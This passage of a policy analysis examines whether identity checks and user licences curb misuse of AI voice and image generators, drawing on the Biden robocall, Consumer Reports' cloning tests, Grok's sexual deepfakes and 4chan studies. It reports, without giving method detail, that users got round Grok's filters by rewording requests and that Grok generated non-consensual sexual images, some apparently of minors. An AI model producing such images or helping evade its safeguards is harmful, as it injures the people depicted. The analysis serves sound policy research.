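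Even a perfect trace from an AI image to the account that made it could lead investigators to someone who had not deceived anybody. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI image of a child trapped under rubble spread across Chinese social media. Its creator had posted it two months earlier and said it was AI-generated. Other people removed that context and presented the image as a photograph of the disaster, and police in Qinghai province detained one of them.

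Chinese courts have also held companies responsible. In a case publicised in 2025, the Beijing Internet Court found a seller liable for promoting books with an AI imitation of a well-known educator's voice. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the AI companion app Alien Chat, one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, because users' conversations with the app were obscene. The developers appealed, and a higher court began hearing the case in January 2026. The app produced text, and many of its users were adults who had chosen that kind of conversation. In many other countries neither the developers nor the users would have committed a crime.

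All the official totals are hard to interpret, as the Alien Chat case suggests. The 960,000 items that the CAC removed can include pornography, political rumours and advertising for unregistered AI products as well as deepfakes of real people. A larger total may mean more misuse, more inspectors or a broader definition of what is illegal. The CAC does not report how many offenders it found through the identity records of AI services, or how many of those had used a rented account. Without those numbers, nobody can separate the effect of the identity rule from the effects of censorship, policing and labels.

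Crime figures do not show whether identity checks on AI tools reduced fraud. Chinese police said they had solved 437,000 cases of phone and online fraud in 2023 and 294,000 in 2024. A fall in solved cases could mean less fraud or less successful policing. In the same period, China and its neighbours raided scam compounds in northern Myanmar and sent tens of thousands of suspects to China, which could explain a large decline even if the identity checks had no effect. The identity rule also took effect in every province on the same day, so researchers cannot compare provinces with and without it.

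Researchers have learned more from an earlier rule, a June 2017 cybersecurity law that made Chinese websites verify the people who post on them. Li and Hui, in *The Impact of Anonymity* (2019), examined 1.9 million posts on three large forums to see whether users stopped sharing pirated material. Piracy fell very briefly, then rose above its earlier level. Users may have been cautious at first and relaxed when they saw that hardly anyone got into trouble, much as CB operators had learned to ignore the FCC.

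*User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found a better result for the same law. China's two most popular social media sites for investors introduced the checks at different times, so the researchers could compare the site that already had them with the one that did not. Information quality improved on the site with checks. Investors on these sites may care about their standing with other users and worry about rules against market manipulation. People who share pirated films, however, get thanks from other users and rarely hear from the police, and someone who makes sexual deepfakes for an appreciative forum is in a position closer to theirs.

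## Identity checks by companies that sell voice cloning and image generation

Outside China, companies that sell AI generators mostly decide for themselves how much to find out about their customers. The investigation of the fake Biden robocall of January 2024 gives some idea of how much companies' customer records matter, because American authorities identified the people behind the call and published a detailed account of how they did it.

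### How investigators traced the fake Biden call

The political consultant Steve Kramer wrote a script, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), and emailed it on the morning of Saturday 20 January to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the voice with software from ElevenLabs, sent back two versions 76 minutes later and received $150. On Sunday evening, two days before the primary, the firm Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls to New Hampshire voters with the recording.

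Kramer had the calls display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party (Fortune, 2024). Sullivan had nothing to do with the calls and found out about them when voters began phoning her. She complained to the state attorney general the next morning.

The calls could be traced, although Kramer had told the magician that the false number made this impossible. A false number changes only what appears on the recipient's phone, and each phone company still knows which company passed it the call. An industry group that traces illegal robocalls followed this chain back and found by 31 January that some of the calls had entered the network through Lingo Telecom, which had received them from a company called Life Corp. On 7 February, in response to a subpoena, Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting had used its equipment to make the calls for Kramer. Life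 also handed over emails in which Kramer had supplied the recording, the list of voters and the number to display.

Phone company records therefore led investigators to Kramer 17 days after the calls, before either man confessed. The magician told his story to NBC News on 23 February, and Kramer publicly accepted responsibility three days later. Both men then gave the authorities useful evidence. Kramer said in an interview that he had chosen Sullivan's number deliberately, which helped the FCC show that he meant to deceive people.

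The AI account seems to have contributed very little. Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, analysed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had produced it, but this did not identify the user. To do that, ElevenLabs would have had to search its logs for the recording or the script. The FCC cites Pindrop's analysis and the magician's interview as evidence that the voice came from ElevenLabs, but it cites no records from ElevenLabs.

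A user licence would have put the magician's verified name in those logs. Investigators might then have reached him within a day or two, and he might have led them to Kramer. But he would presumably have qualified for a licence, and revoking it would not have stopped the calls, because Voice Broadcasting had placed the last one by 7:12 on the Sunday evening. According to Kramer, the magician did not know how Kramer planned to use the recording, which would make him much like an unwitting straw purchaser of guns.

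Robocalls are unusually easy to trace because they pass through companies that keep records and share them in an organised way. Someone who uploads a fake recording to an anonymous forum leaves no such records, so those held by the AI company might be the only lead.

### What happened after investigators identified him

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the case was so serious. The offence was displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm, so Kramer could have received the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. He had 30 days to pay before the Justice Department took over collection, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. In June 2025 he told the Associated Press that he would not pay.

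That month a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. According to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer admitted organising the calls but said he wanted to warn people about AI. His side argued that the law on voter suppression did not apply because the Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary. They also pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

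Kramer did lose a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, after refusing to take part in it. A federal judge ordered him to pay each of the voters $7,500, according to The Center Square, and banned him from running similar schemes. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers said in December 2025 that Kramer planned to defy that order too.

The authorities had more success with the phone company, Lingo, which agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed, and to check its customers' identities more thoroughly. A company that needs the regulator's goodwill to stay in business has good reason to settle. This is one argument for making AI companies liable, as Miotti and Wasil suggest, instead of relying on penalties for their users.

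Kramer's case gives reason to doubt that identifying users deters misuse. He seems to have thought that a false phone number made him untraceable, though his chance of being caught turned out to be high. The formal penalties he has accepted are also small, although he spent a year facing charges that could have put him in prison for decades. A licence would not have changed the jury's view of New Hampshire's election law.

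### Checking the user or checking the speaker

A voice-cloning company can check who its customer is and whether the person whose voice the customer wants to clone has agreed. These two checks work differently and stop different kinds of misuse.

Checks on the customer range from weak to fairly strong. An email address proves almost nothing about who the customer is. A payment card is better, because a bank normally knows who holds it. For a full identity check, the customer photographs a passport or driving licence and then appears on live video, so the company can compare the customer's face with the photo on the document.

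A company can check the speaker's consent by displaying a statement agreeing to the cloning and having the speaker read it aloud. Software then compares the recording with the sample the customer wants to clone, and the company refuses the request if the voices differ. Changing the statement each time is safer because a customer is less likely to find an existing recording of the speaker saying the right words.

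A consent check would have been much more useful than an identity check in the Biden case, because the magician could have proved who he was but could not have got the president to read out a consent statement. It also works before any harm occurs, without relying on the police or requiring the company to keep a list of its customers' names.

A consent check does not stop a fraudster who uses an invented voice, such as that of a fictional bank official. It also blocks some harmless cloning. A comedian could not clone a politician's voice, a family could not recreate the voice of a dead relative, and someone who has lost the ability to speak could not restore their voice from old recordings. Company staff could approve such cases individually, but that would cost more and take longer.

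Consent is harder to check for images. A photograph may show several people, and the customer may have a good reason to edit it without finding all of them. A service could ask the person pictured to take a live selfie and compare the two faces. That would probably have stopped the New Jersey pupils who made sexual images of their classmates, because the girls would not have cooperated. But it would be unreasonable to require a selfie when someone only wants to brighten a wedding photo, so a company would have to limit the check to requests that put a recognisable person in a realistic new scene. Services that work from written descriptions have no photograph to compare, and would need another way to recognise requests for images of real people.

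The reminder about consent that China requires companies to give their users may in practice be little better than a tick box.

### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment of six voice-cloning products. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, as a scammer might with a recording from social media. They concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

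ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the researchers to tick a box, or give a similar assurance, that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers got round this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript required the user to record a consent statement. NBC Miami describes this as somewhat effective because the statement is difficult to fake without another cloning service, but IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports thought users could easily get past it.

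Claburn reports in The Register that the researchers needed only a name and an email address to open accounts for four of the products.

| Product | Name and email enough for an account? | Check on the speaker's consent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | No | User's assurance |
| Speechify | Yes | User's assurance |
| PlayHT | Yes | User's assurance |
| Lovo | Yes | User's assurance |
| Resemble AI | No | Recording in real time, which the researchers got round |
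| Descript | Yes | Recorded consent statement |

Descript had the best check on the person whose voice was being cloned, but one of the weakest checks on the customer. ElevenLabs asked its customers for more information but accepted their word that the speaker had consented. A regulator that graded companies only on how well they knew their users would therefore have ranked Descript below ElevenLabs, even though Descript made it harder to clone a stranger's voice.

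The results also suggest that a consent check at one company would mostly displace misuse to other products. Anyone Descript turned away could have used one of four other products by ticking a box. In the displacement formula, m would be close to 1 until nearly all the companies adopted a similar check, and even then people could use downloadable voice models.

Consumer Reports tested how easily someone could make a clone, not how often people misuse them. A company with a weak check at the start might still block scam scripts or close abusive accounts later. The test is also 21 months old, and any of the products may have changed since. It is still a useful record of what companies did when checks were voluntary, more than a year after the Biden robocall drew national attention to the risk.

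Consumer Reports wants companies to use technical means to confirm the speaker's consent. It also recommends that they collect customers' card details, names and emails so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer, according to Jikguard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). Collecting these details is a mild form of identity verification, and professional fraudsters could get around it with stolen cards.

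Consumer Reports argues that selling a voice-cloning product with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to complete a rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies responsible if they knowingly help fraudsters. It also urged state attorneys general to investigate voice-cloning apps. Consumer protection lawsuits could raise standards across the industry without a licensing scheme.

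### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

The most recent official American figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all online crime.

| Type of complaint mentioning AI | Complaints | Reported losses |
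|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Fraudulent business emails and payment requests | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million |
| All complaints mentioning AI, including other types | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

The FBI's closest figure for voice-clone fraud is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these, less than 1% of the total for scams involving AI. Fraudsters also use cloned voices in other categories of scam, such as ordering company payments or faking celebrity endorsements of investments. But those categories include scams in which AI only wrote the messages, and the FBI does not separate the two, so its figures don't give a total for losses to voice cloning.

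The total probably misses many cases. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the centre labels a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. A victim who believed a fake voice may never learn that it was fake. The FBI reports more than $8 billion in total investment fraud, of which $632 million had a reported AI link, and takes the gap as evidence that many victims do not realise AI was involved. This evidence is weak, because criminals can also run investment fraud without AI.

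Some victims may also report that a scammer used AI when the scammer did not. Criminals were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent can mistake a crying stranger for a relative. A victim who later reads about AI scams may assume the voice was cloned.

The figures don't show a trend either, since 2025 was the first year in which the FBI published AI-related complaints separately, so they can't show whether companies' existing checks have reduced fraud. Financial losses are also a poor measure of harassment and extortion, because a sexual deepfake may cost its victim no money.

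Investment fraud makes up about 71% of the reported AI losses. A reliable consent check on voice and video generators could remove some of the fake celebrities who promote it, but fraudsters would still have the chatbots that help them hold thousands of conversations at once. A user licence for voice and image generators would not cover those chatbots either. The share of misuse on covered services (s in the displacement formula) may therefore be small for fraud, even if every voice company takes part.

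### Why foreign fraud groups are hard to deter

Criminals abroad run much of the fraud against Americans. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. These groups could presumably also force their workers to open accounts with a company that sells voice cloning or image generation, and to show their faces to a camera for the identity check. The company would then have correctly verified the name of a trafficked worker, but it wouldn't know who runs the scam.

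Even an accurate name is useful only if police in the right country act on it. The FBI has had some success in India, where its joint operations with local police led to about 175 arrests in 2025. In the same year the bureau received more than 80,000 complaints about the two kinds of fraud it associates with call centres, or about 460 for each arrest. The comparison is crude because not all those calls came from India and one arrest can stop a scam with hundreds of victims. In December, for example, Indian police arrested six people from a network near Delhi that had cheated more than 600 Americans. But the ratio suggests that p in the deterrence model is low for most people involved in these scams, and knowing which of them used a voice generator would not raise it much.

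Victims' complaints helped persuade the Indian police to pursue that network. Tracing payments can also work quickly. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds handled 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. That is only about 3% of all reported losses, but far more than the $5 million that victims lost to distress scams. The team can get funds frozen without knowing who made a fake voice, or whether the voice was fake.

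A licence is more likely to work against a pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate than against a scam compound, because the police, a parent or a school can easily reach the pupil. But scam compounds do far more financial damage.

### Fake documents and faces

An identity check can also fail because the identity is false. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks that criminals were using deepfakes to get past their checks. Banks had been reporting more of these deepfakes since 2023 (FinCEN, 2024). Criminals had used AI to alter or invent identity documents, photographs and videos, and sometimes combined these with stolen personal details. Some had opened accounts this way and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds.

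The warning does not include the number of accounts criminals opened, and it draws largely on cases that banks noticed and reported. But it shows that forged identities have passed checks at institutions legally required to verify their customers. A company selling cheap subscriptions to a voice generator would probably spend less on each check and let more forgeries through.

FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks, among other measures. It acknowledges that criminals may be able to generate live responses too, although inconsistencies could reveal the fakes. Banks often found forged documents only when they reviewed them a second time, or after unusual account activity, such as money being sent out as soon as it came in. AI companies don't see such payments, so they would have to monitor what their customers generate, which means reading scripts and looking at images that lawful users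 may want to keep private.

When someone opens an account with a stolen passport, the account's records point to the passport's real owner, just as a copied call sign in amateur radio points to the operator it was assigned to. The passport's owner could be suspected of fraud, which is much more serious than being blamed for rude messages.

Stricter checks would stop more forgeries, but every lawful customer would have to go through them too. The company would also have to store or pass on many more passport photographs and face scans. If hackers stole them, as they stole the records of Nate and Cyworld in South Korea, criminals could use them to forge new identities, and the victims could not replace their faces the way they could replace a stolen card.

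## Grok's restriction of image editing to paying subscribers

On 9 January 2026 the social network X restricted image generation by Grok, its built-in chatbot, to paying subscribers. X held subscribers' payment details and could cancel their accounts, so a subscription worked like a weak user licence with no eligibility test. Several groups had counted Grok's sexual images just before the restriction, and researchers sampled its output again afterwards. This makes the episode the closest thing so far to a field test of licensing, though a messy one, because X blocked some images for everyone five days later.

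### From the editing feature to the block

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owned X at the time. In late December 2025 it gave Grok a feature for altering photographs. A user could reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and describe a change, and the altered picture would appear in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. With Grok, a single public reply did all of this.

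Requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

X's safety team first warned users, on 3 January, that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension (*X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*). Six days later, X introduced the payment rule, which was supposed to limit access to people who gave X their full account and payment details (Figueiredo, 2026, *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*).

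On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X kept the payment rule as an "extra layer of protection". It said the rule would help ensure that people who abused Grok to break the law or X's policies "can be held accountable", which is also the usual argument for a user licence. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) also describes the rule as a way to prevent abuse by anonymous users.

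### How many images Grok made before the rule

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies about 23,000 in total. With so few cases in the sample, sampling error alone could put that total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

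CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more than sampling error. It covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell altered photos of real people from pictures of invented ones. Some people may also have asked Grok to edit photos of themselves.

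Conger and colleagues aimed for a more cautious figure and counted only images of women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were probably sexualised images of women.

Even the lower figure is very large compared with earlier deepfake sites. In research described in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), Genevieve Oh found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January. Five leading deepfake websites averaged 79 an hour.

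### What changed between 9 and 14 January

Grok's public output fell quickly after the payment rule, which Conger and colleagues report significantly reduced the number of images. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 53% of the images the group collected around the New Year showed people in minimal clothing. The group's *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% by 13 or 14 January. Verified users, who normally have a paid subscription, made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

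A rough calculation suggests that the payment rule cannot explain all of this. Suppose Grok made 100 images before the rule, 53 of them showing people in minimal clothing, and that subscribers and free users asked for the same kinds of picture. Excluding free users would leave 22 images, about 12 of them showing minimal clothing. The number of such images would fall by 78%, but their share would stay at 53%.

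Something else must have changed for the share to fall below 10%. Subscribers may have wanted different pictures from the start, or they may have become more careful once regulators and journalists were watching. AI Forensics interprets the drop as a sign that X had added some safeguards. If so, X may have started blocking images before it announced the block, leaving hardly any time when the payment rule operated alone.

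The rule also left other ways of using Grok open. It stopped free users from getting images by replying to Grok in public, but TechSpot (2026) reports that they could still edit pictures through X's desktop site and app. On 15 January, a day after X restated the rule, Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still do so. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, also found in *Grok'd* that Grok's own website required no login, bank card or proof of age.

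AI Forensics found that images from Grok's own website and app were far more explicit than those on X. Someone X turned away could therefore make a more explicit picture for free on Grok's site or app. Outsiders could not count these private images, so m in the displacement formula is unknown. Still, a picture that stays on its maker's computer does less harm than one posted under a woman's own photo, where she and her followers will see it. The payment rule may have reduced public harassment more than the making of sexual deepfakes.

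### Did a card on file make users accountable?

CIR criticised X for charging for a harmful feature but saw some value in the payment rule. A banned user who has to provide billing information will find it harder to come back or run several accounts. X accepts cryptocurrency for some payments, which weakens the link to a real person, but CIR thinks the rule would still put off many casual users.

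Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that users could easily give false details or pay by temporary methods, and that identifying an offender helps only after the image exists. The British government called the rule "insulting" to victims because it turned an unlawful service into a premium one.

Many people who misused Grok may have been subscribers already. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said this was true of many accounts that had made sexual images of her. The figures from AI Forensics are consistent with her account. Paying subscribers were a small minority of X's users, yet verified users made more than a fifth of Grok's images, and about half of all its images at the time showed people in minimal clothing. It seems unlikely that having their payment details on file kept subscribers from making such images, though they may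 have mostly requested harmless pictures.

Lefkowitz (2026) audited 43 incidents in which users had Grok sexualise a particular person. Fontana and colleagues report that Lefkowitz found users choosing substitute words to get past the safeguards. Lefkowitz also argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. An audit of 43 selected incidents cannot show how common such misuse was or whether the payment rule reduced it. But the criticism of the rule is sound in one respect, because charging for a generator does not change what it will produce.

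### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined how often Grok still made sexual images of real people after both of X's measures. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok at random times of day. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexual image of a real person and received one. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images.

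In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Leaving these out reduces the share to 2.94%. The researchers could not check consent in the other cases either, but users who asked for a sexual image of somebody else probably lacked that person's consent in most cases.

It is tempting to conclude that X's measures cut the problem from 65% to 3%, but the two figures measure different things:

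| Source | Period | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images, including swimwear and invented people | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
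| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations where a user requested and got a sexual image of a real person | 2.94% to 3.05% |

CCDH would count a picture of an invented woman on a beach, but the Delft researchers would not. CCDH counted single images and relied on an AI tool, while the Delft team counted conversations and rejected 42% of the cases its AI model had flagged. The New Year figures also come from the height of a craze that Musk had helped start. Such crazes usually fade, so the share would probably have fallen somewhat even if X had done nothing.

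Deleted pictures matter less. Even if all 1,436 conversations with missing images had contained sexual deepfakes, the Delft figure would rise only to about 5.8%. But the researchers have no sample from before X's measures, and they say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. They do establish that sexual deepfakes kept appearing every week under both the payment rule and the block.

### Price, effort, identification and blocking

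The payment rule charged users, made them go to the trouble of subscribing, and made them easier for X to identify. Each of these would affect different people. A fee of about $8 a month, which is what St. Clair had paid, might discourage someone who wanted one picture as a joke. It would do little to restrain heavy users, because subscribers pay nothing extra for each additional image. Having to enter card details mostly stops people acting on impulse. Identification deters only people who think that X or the police will act.

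Hardly anything changed on 9 January for existing subscribers, who had already paid and whose details X already had. If their requests became less abusive over the next few days, the cause would have to be fear of punishment, embarrassment or new filters, not the price or effort of subscribing. Comparing their requests just before and after the rule would therefore be a useful test of whether identifying users reduces abuse, though any unannounced filters would spoil it. To separate the effects of payment and identification properly, X would have had to charge some users without identifying them and identify others without charging them.

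The block announced on 14 January seems to have stopped much of what it targeted. Conger and colleagues found in the following week that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot cites a report that people in Britain could often get round the block by rewording a request. In the Delft data, only 5.2% of confirmed cases involved a specific request for swimwear, while 54.1% involved a change to a sexualised outfit of any kind, bikinis included, and 60.4% involved making clothes more revealing. A case could fall into several categories. Users may have switched to requests that the filter did not recognise, but this is a guess, because nobody sorted the earlier requests in the same way.

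A better filter might have caught many of the early requests, because more than half of the abusive requests that CIR collected in one hour on 7 January contained similar or repeated wording. But CIR found those requests by searching for keywords, which would make them look more alike than they were. CIR also took only 15 minutes to find two ways that users were evading the safeguards, so a company would have to keep updating its filter.

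Unlike identification, blocking works before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on the police or on knowing users' names. A consent check for voice cloning has the same advantages. The main drawback of blocking is that it refuses some harmless requests, such as those from a shop that sells swimwear or from people editing their own photos.

The payment rule burdened far more lawful users than people who misused Grok. Of the 19,998 people in the Delft data who asked Grok for an image, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case. If X applied the rule to everyone, the other 96% would also have had to pay and give X their details.

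### Bans, lawsuits and reports to the police

X's promise of accountability depended on its taking action against the users it identified. Later in January, Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reported that X had not confirmed banning anyone since the outcry began. However, St. Clair, one of the victims, lost her subscriber status. She told Nolan that X removed it without notice or a refund after she complained publicly about the images.

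The Delft data also suggest that X made little use of bans. Nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, or about 34 each in just over five weeks. They had probably made more, since the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations. If the payment rule was working, X had payment details for all nine. Banning them early could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases in the sample, unless they had returned under other names. X could have banned them without knowing who they were, because their requests were public and came from the same accounts.

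Prosecuting heavy users would be harder. CIR found some indication of location for 16 of the 20 accounts that made the most requests in its data. Those 16 were spread over at least ten countries, including Argentina, Egypt, India and Britain, whose laws on sexual deepfakes differ. A payment record could help police in each country confirm a suspect's name, but only if they opened a case and X cooperated.

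In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). The case was the first of its kind, and it shows that the company could pursue at least one user by name. But a single lawsuit, six months after users made millions of images, would barely change p, the chance of punishment as other users see it. There seems to be no public report of police catching a subscriber through X's payment records.

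xAI also reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes such reports to the police. The center has said that these reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Collecting users' details does not help investigators if the company's reports are too incomplete to act on.

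### Grok in late 2026

In June, journalists still found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own website, two months after X's safety team had said it prohibited them. The pictures disappeared after the journalists asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Around the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner said there was no evidence yet that the new restrictions were working, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

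The dispute has since gone to court, where the main question is whether the company or its users are responsible. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, describes cases brought by people in Wisconsin, Tennessee and California. xAI responds that users made the images. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia brought the first state lawsuits against SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The states accuse the company of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards.

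The company replied that offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). That does not fit what AI Forensics saw around the New Year, when simple, direct requests were enough. The company also said it had tightened its protections, which are now meant to block any request for explicit images of minors or real people. If the states win, AI companies will have a stronger reason to block such images, since knowing which customer asked for one would not necessarily protect them from being sued.

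## Open-weight models and the forums that make sexual deepfakes

X could restrict Grok because Grok is a hosted service, but no company can do the same to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on how much misuse already comes from private copies. The best evidence comes from three 2026 studies of sexual deepfakes, which all draw partly on 4chan, a lightly moderated forum where most people post anonymously.

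### What one 4chan board produced

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 80,366 posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual images. The posts dated from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Classification software picked out 24,105 sexual deepfakes, including 8,203 videos.

Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of them. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%, but much of the earlier evidence came from MrDeepfakes, a large site that accepted only deepfakes of celebrities, so the difference does not show a trend. The newer figure is also uncertain, because the software for recognising celebrities was 88% accurate in a test on 100 images and would presumably count a picture of an invented woman as a non-celebrity. The requests are better evidence because they show whom users wanted to target. Of 16,876 requests, 12,615 (75%) were for non-celebrities.

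Cui and colleagues found 61 users who posted under a fixed name and contributed at least five deepfakes each. Together they posted 4,981 deepfakes, 21% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, about 19 a day, and requests peaked when that person opened new threads. Seventeen of the 61 gave other users technical advice. Some anonymous users may have posted just as many deepfakes, but nobody can link their posts together.

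Police who identified those 61 people could therefore disrupt a fifth of the board's output. A register of licensed users would help the police only if those people had used licensed tools.

### How much came from open-weight models

Cui and colleagues attribute 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download versions of both. Adding the next most common open family in each category raises the totals to 57.7% of images and 73.8% of videos. If these figures are right, closed models made at most about 42% of the images and 26% of the videos, and probably less, because the remainder likely includes other open models.

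These shares depend on a commercial detector, which picks up traces that different generators leave in their output and ranks the likely sources. Cui and colleagues used the top-ranked source for each image. For each video, they ran the detector on five random frames and used the model that came up most often. They left out 2,363 photographs in which AI had altered only the clothing, because the detector often classifies such pictures as real.

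They did not test how often the detector identifies the right model. Users often adapt open models with extra training, which may change the traces, and a detector cannot correctly identify a generator it was not trained on. The models that users shared with one another came mostly from the same families as the images, which somewhat supports the results. But users can share only open models, so the links they posted could not have revealed heavy use of closed tools.

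Even a correct guess about which model was used does not show where it ran. Customers can also use Wan through a hosted service, and a commercial undressing website may run an open model on its own computers. Some of the output that Cui and colleagues attribute to open models could therefore have come from companies that could check their users. However, they saw only a few cases of users getting around the restrictions of general-purpose hosted tools.

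A study of a different 4chan board suggests that hosted tools had a larger role there. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025. Grok accounted for 12.9% of the comments that mentioned a model, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. People may discuss a tool without using it, so these percentages don't measure how much of the output each tool produced.

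It seems likely that more than half of the deepfakes on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied came from open models, and that private users made most of those. But the displacement formula requires a figure for misuse as a whole, and 4chan is unrepresentative because people with the skill to run a model privately go there to show off their work. A pupil who makes one picture on a website and sends it to a group chat would not appear in the data.

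### After a new law and the closure of MrDeepfakes

In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people online without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images promptly when victims ask. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes closed, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service.

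Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on 4chan and two other forums they do not name. They used the synthetic control method, as the handgun studies did, but built each comparison from the forum's other pornographic sections, not other states. Their data ran from November 2024 to September 2025.

| Section of the forum | Weekly posts compared with expected level | Weekly new contributors compared with expected level | Probability of a chance result |
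|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous | 10% |
| First unnamed forum, deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 4% |
| Second unnamed forum, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 | 2% |
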